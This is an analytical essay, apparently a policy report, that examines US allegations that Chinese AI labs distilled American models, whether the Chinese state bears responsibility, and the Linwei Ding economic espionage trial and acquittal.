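Some of the advisory's details are wrong or at least muddled. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of the twelve existed. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant the updates DeepSeek made to both models later in 2025. Even so, the twelve include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies gave.

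Their list for Moonshot has eighteen entries, but two of them, "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image", are names for the same Google model. GPT-oss-20b is an odd entry on a list of things Moonshot took, because OpenAI gave away its weights under a licence that lets people build on it.

The slips don't cast much doubt on the finding that the companies copied American models, which Anthropic had documented separately. The two accounts may overlap, since the agencies probably took much of their detail from American companies' logs. The slips do suggest that the agencies assembled the advisory in a hurry. Outsiders can check its model names and dates, but not the phrase about government awareness.

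### Awareness measured against the three tests

Article 8 requires that a state instruct, direct or control a company's conduct, so knowing about the conduct and letting it continue is not enough. Another rule, which the International Court of Justice applied against Albania in 1949, forbids a state to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. To use this rule, the United States would have to show that the copying violated its rights as a state, which would be difficult when the complaint is mainly that customers broke private companies' terms of use.

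If Beijing knew about a copying campaign, it is slightly more likely to have directed it, because a government must know about anything it orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Beijing directed 20% of such campaigns, and that it knew about all of those and 70% of the rest. Learning that Beijing knew about a particular campaign would then raise the chance that it directed that campaign from 20% to about 26%.

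The best argument for holding Beijing responsible is that it tolerated the copying. The Chinese government can restrain its AI companies when it wants to, as it did in April when its planning agency told three of them not to take American capital without permission. If it knew about the copying for almost two years and did nothing, it must have been content to let it continue. That seems a fair criticism of Chinese policy, and it would justify pressing Beijing to act and perhaps penalizing the industry. But if the government only permitted the copying, the order would have come from inside the lab.

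Under the American legal test, whether a theft benefits a foreign government depends on what the thief intended or knew. The agencies attribute business motives to the companies, such as catching up with American models and spending less time and money on training. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* also reports their warning that progress in Chinese AI could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies. Those stronger capabilities are a possible consequence of the copying, and would matter in court only if the people at the labs expected them.

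A prosecutor would first need to show that a trade secret was stolen, and it is doubtful that the answers a company sends to its account holders qualify. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist said that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law offers a clear claim against distillation.

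The copying fits the 2015 pledge's wording on purpose better, since the agencies describe taking for commercial advantage. But the pledge rules out only knowing support, and awareness of the copying is not by itself support. Tacit encouragement, if CyberScoop's paraphrase is accurate, would be a borderline case, and Beijing would answer that distillation is not theft.

### From "China-based companies" to "China"

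Much of this caution disappears in headlines and speeches. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names China in its headline, but the article is about the six companies and includes the agencies' hedged phrase in its second paragraph. The Washington Examiner covered the April memo on "foreign entities" under the headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That article also says the entities were "cracking into" American networks, whereas Kratsios had written about people using accounts on the American companies' own services. CyberScoop's reporter presented the agencies' phrase about the six companies' "AI development strategy" as a point about China's industrial policy.

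Politicians did the same. Bill Huizenga, the Republican congressman who sponsored the House bill, said it was critical to "prevent China from stealing these technological advancements" (The New Indian Express, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (Associated Press, 2026).

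A headline that accuses "China" of copying American models may refer only to Chinese companies, so it is a mistake to cite it as proof of state theft. Kratsios was more careful in July, when the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. He called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to covert industrial distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He still did not say the Chinese government was involved.

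### Replies from Beijing and the labs

The Chinese government answered on the companies' behalf. In April a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American claims groundless and a smear on China's AI industry. The Commerce Ministry replied at greater length on 9 September, the day after the advisory. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* includes a translation. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies use worldwide, including American ones. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private commercial interests, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

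The ministry has a point about distillation, which both Anthropic and the agencies call a legitimate technique. It also said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and that it is a double standard to call the practice an attack when Chinese companies do it. This is less convincing because Chinese labs mostly publish their weights for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to train competitors. American companies should be more embarrassed by the comparison with their own training data, since authors, artists and publishers are suing them for using copyrighted work without permission.

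Beijing's defense of the practice did not make the copying its own act under article 11, because the ministry denied that there was any wrongdoing for Beijing to adopt.

Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Innocent and guilty companies alike would have had a reason to deny the charge, and Chinese companies may prefer to leave such disputes to their government.

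### How much the copying gave the labs

If distillation produced most of the Chinese labs' recent progress, then Beijing has gained a great deal from it, no matter who ordered it. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is smaller than it sounds. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude ran to 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many.

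That comparison also understates the value of the copied text. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of ordinary writing, then use much smaller sets of good examples to teach it to reason or write code. A few billion tokens from a stronger model could matter a lot at that later stage. Volume alone therefore cannot settle how much the copying helped, and *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

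People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reported in November that, according to an unnamed US official, Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the British government estimated that the leading Chinese models with published weights were about eight months behind the American frontier and that distillation had likely helped them. Reuters also reported that, in talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, so by then Beijing knew of the issue and had a position on it.

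### Would the pattern hold for stolen weights?

A lab can distill a model with little government help. It needs accounts, money and engineers who know what to ask the model, so even a military institute could do it on a small scale without a commercial lab. Stealing weights requires breaking into a well-defended company or recruiting someone who works there. Intelligence services routinely do both, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly remain vulnerable to the most capable of them.

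The finding that companies did the distilling, probably with Beijing's knowledge, is therefore a poor guide to who would steal weights. If a Chinese lab turned out to hold stolen weights, the state would be much more likely to have been involved in the theft than in the distillation. There could be exceptions, as in the imagined theft, because a company could pay a contractor or an insider without telling any official.

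Attributing a theft of weights would also rest on different evidence. Anthropic could connect accounts to researchers because the labs had to keep sending its service new questions. A thief needs to succeed only once and might leave no trace of who wanted the weights. Investigators would probably learn more about the hackers than about the lab, the reverse of what happened with distillation.

The disclosures are better evidence of the demand for stolen weights. They suggest that at least six Chinese companies want American capabilities, will break American companies' rules to get them, and have the staff to turn them into products within months. A state hacker with a stolen model could easily find a lab to use it. Distillation has also given the labs an easier alternative to theft. American companies' efforts to block it may already have helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. As those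 efforts improve, the labs may have more reason to accept stolen weights or even ask for them.

Beijing's tolerance of distillation may not extend to stolen models. Officials can defend distillation because the technique is common and the law on it is unclear, but no government defends breaking into a company to copy its model. If the Chinese government learned that a private lab had done this on its own, it might punish the lab to protect relations with Washington, or it might keep quiet and ask for a copy. Its handling of distillation gives little indication of which it would choose.

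## The Linwei Ding trial and the legal test of benefit to a foreign government

Prosecutors who charge someone with stealing for a foreign government must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than American agencies needed to meet when they judged that Beijing "likely" knew about distillation. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found that prosecutors had met that standard against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of taking AI secrets while he worked with two Chinese companies. In August the trial judge threw out that part of the verdict, leaving Ding convicted only of trade secret theft.

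### Two crimes in one Act

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Section 1832 covers ordinary trade secret theft, whether or not a foreigner is involved. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. Section 1831 covers economic espionage and requires instead that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent, such as an official or representative of that government. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for ordinary theft.

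Both sections also apply to people who receive or possess a secret they know was stolen. The managers of a lab that accepted a stolen model could therefore commit economic espionage if they meant the PLA to have it, even if the thief acted only for money.

A commercial company can be an instrumentality, because the Act's definition covers any organisation "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". The bill's Senate managers explained in 1996 that "substantially" meant material or significant, and that they did not want a mathematical test. A government's majority shareholding would not be enough by itself, and a holding of only 10% would not exempt a company. The managers wanted courts to ask whether the government directed the company's activities in practice.

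State investors in a lab like DeepSeek have an economic interest of nearly 5% but hardly any votes. The government does not substantially own, command, manage or dominate the lab. "Sponsored" is harder to rule out, because a city that paid most of a lab's computing bills might be a substantial sponsor even if it owned no shares. Without such support, the lab is probably not an instrumentality. A thief who copied a model so that this lab could sell a better chatbot would be guilty only under section 1832. If he knew that the lab would pass the file to a PLA institute, however, section 1831 would apply regardless of who owns the lab, because the institute is part of a foreign government.

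Suppose that three provincial and city bodies hold 60% of a second lab, appoint most of its directors and approve its research plan each year. The yearly approval is better evidence than the 60% stake, and together these facts would very likely make the lab an instrumentality. Stealing a model for this lab's chatbot could then be economic espionage, even if the purpose was purely commercial and no ministry ever saw the file. A defence lawyer would surely argue that the law also requires the thief to have known who ran the lab. The American definition is looser here than the international rules on state responsibility, which require state control of the particular act, but much stricter than the Pentagon's test for its list of military companies, under which an informal association with an industry ministry can be enough.

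### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

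The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three concern the AI chips that Google designs itself, including their internal specifications and the software that manages them. Two concern the systems Google builds around chips it buys from another company, and two concern a network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the categories includes model weights. Someone with Ding's files would know a good deal about how Google joins thousands of chips into one machine for training models, but would still have to get the chips, build the machine and train a model.

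The first company was Rongshu, an early-stage firm in Beijing that planned to develop software to speed up AI work on graphics chips. In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, its chief executive emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent that winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded the second company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. In November he transferred 7% of Zhisuan to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, in return for capital. That month he also circulated a company document that described his team's experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

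Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was pitching Zhisuan in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he was at work. Google noticed a new batch of uploads in December 2023. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

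### The evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged only theft. The second, in February 2025, added seven counts of economic espionage, one for each category of secret, and described three documents in support:

- On 17 November 2023 Ding sent Zhisuan's employees a presentation that cited two Chinese government policies, one of which called for high-performance computing infrastructure.
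- In December 2023 he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that pays people to bring knowledge back from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".
- A Zhisuan memo of 14 December 2023 indicated that the company intended to sell its services to state-controlled bodies, including government agencies and universities.

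At trial, prosecutors also presented evidence that Ding meant to benefit two Chinese government-controlled entities by helping one develop an AI supercomputer and working with the other on custom chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

All of this evidence concerns what Ding himself wrote or planned. The indictment does not cite the National Intelligence Law, Party organisations or state shareholders in either company. The dates were awkward from the start, because each espionage count covers June 2022 to 17 April 2023 and the earliest of the three documents is from exactly seven months after that period ended.

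Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June 2025 (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). He held that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, despite the word "espionage" in its title. Under his reading, the benefit to a foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical, whereas section 1832 requires an economic benefit.

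Chhabria thought the memo about selling to public bodies was enough for the charge to go to trial. He found the argument that Ding wanted to advance China's national AI goals much weaker. Prosecutors would have to show that Ding meant to benefit the government, "not solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests", and Chhabria suspected that Ding was pursuing an opportunity the government offered. Many founders, in China and elsewhere, quote government policy to investors, so a slide that does so is weak evidence of wanting to serve the state.

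### The verdict and the acquittal

The defence told the jury that the documents were not trade secrets. "You can be a bad employee", Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich said in her opening statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She accused Google and the prosecutors of turning workplace rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that the defence argued in closing that Ding had never used, transferred or sold the files and that the prosecution's account of his intentions was speculation. After an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

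American judges may set aside a guilty verdict if no rational jury could have reached it on the evidence. Ding's lawyers asked for this on every count. On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Chhabria deferred his ruling on the espionage counts.

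Chhabria had already explained his doubts at a hearing that month. Prosecutors had evidence that in September and October 2023 Ding wanted to work with state bodies, but they had charged thefts that ended in April. Chhabria found it "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did that autumn, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutor Casey Boome said that a jury could reasonably infer that Ding had planned by May 2022 to make his company succeed through state partnerships. Her colleague Molly Priedeman said that the crime had continued until December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own laptop. By then he certainly had state customers in mind. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April and that the prosecution had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said that the government could have fixed the problem at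 trial "with a few sentences".

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven counts. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he wrote that prosecutors had not proved that, while uploading the files, Ding meant or expected to help the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria also wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government affiliations and that nothing indicated Ding meant to hand secrets to an official. Chhabria wrote that the later evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

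The point about timing is the stronger of the two. Someone who sells a supercomputer to a state university hopes to make money, but he also knows that the sale will benefit the university. Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that a plan to provide services to government bodies could satisfy the Act. If prosecutors had based the espionage counts on the December download, the remark about making money would have been the only ground for acquittal, and it might not have been enough.

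Ding could have been guilty of espionage even if he worked only for himself, as long as he knew when he copied the files that a Chinese state body would benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* therefore overstates what prosecutors needed to prove when it attributes the ruling to a failure to show that he was working for China.

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria imposed 12 months less a day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, but he thought that too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* In the August order he had called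 the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

Ding is appealing his theft convictions, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. If the appeals court thinks a rational jury could have inferred the earlier intent, it can restore the jury's verdict without another trial.

### Would ties alone have been enough?

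Prosecutors did not ask the jury to convict Ding merely because Chinese companies have ties to the state, and in law that argument should fail. Section 1831 concerns what the thief intended or knew, and a company's ties prove nothing about that unless he was aware of them. The argument from the National Intelligence Law is also weak because it shows that the government *could* obtain what a company holds, while the Act requires that the thief intend or know that the government *will* benefit. If the duty to assist were enough, Chhabria's distinction between China and its government would have no effect.

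A jury might accept the argument anyway. Ding's jurors took only about three hours to convict him on evidence that the judge thought no rational jury could find sufficient. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes the judge calling it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element. The state-benefit evidence may have seemed stronger to jurors because it came with so much proof of lying and theft, though nobody outside the jury room can know.

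Juries and judges have rejected economic espionage charges in earlier cases because prosecutors had not proved intent. In 2012, for example, a Chicago judge convicted the former Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin of theft but acquitted her of economic espionage, even though she had worked for a Chinese company that developed telecoms technology for the military.

Even state ownership has not guaranteed a conviction. In 2024 a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, of economic espionage and conspiracy. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* notes that her one-page order did not give her reasons, so it does not show which part of the case failed. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against the state-owned Pangang Group during the trial. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the department cannot bring the charges again, according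 to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). In 2014, however, a California jury convicted Walter Liew, a consultant, of economic espionage for selling the chemical company DuPont's secrets to Pangang companies. Liew had contracts with his state-owned customers, so there was little doubt whom he expected to benefit.

A tie can therefore help to prove economic espionage if the thief knew about it at the time of the theft. Prosecutors would have strong evidence against a lab manager who had negotiated a contract with the PLA and then paid someone to copy a better model for that contract. They could make almost no use of a state fund's 0.3% stake, three layers down in a shareholder register that the thief had never read, or of a state investment made a year after the theft.

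Timing would be an even bigger problem with stolen weights. Ding's uploads lasted almost a year, so prosecutors had a long period to search for evidence of his intentions. An insider might copy a model in a few hours and, as Ding apparently did, think about customers later. Prosecutors could also charge people at the recipient lab with knowingly receiving or possessing a stolen secret. Those people would have their own intentions, formed later and perhaps better documented, but they would probably be in China, beyond the reach of an American court.

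That difficulty also limits what we can learn from trials about who receives stolen technology. Ding lived in California, advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to investors and was still in the country when the FBI came. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases showed similar behaviour but "not quite as blatantly". A professional intelligence officer would be more careful, and a hacker in Chengdu would not be available to stand trial, so public trials probably overrepresent people acting for themselves. An acquittal means only that prosecutors did not meet the criminal standard of proof, which is far higher than the "reasonable cause to believe" that officials need to put a company on the Entity List.

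### Punishing the recipients

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, without having to show that the Chinese government had benefited. The department found that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That wording does not mention a foreign government, so it could cover a start-up with no state ties, or any lab that knowingly used a stolen model.

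The finding does not establish that Zhisuan ever used Google's secrets. The defence denied at trial that it had, and the department did not have to prove its case to a jury. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions on the companies and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.
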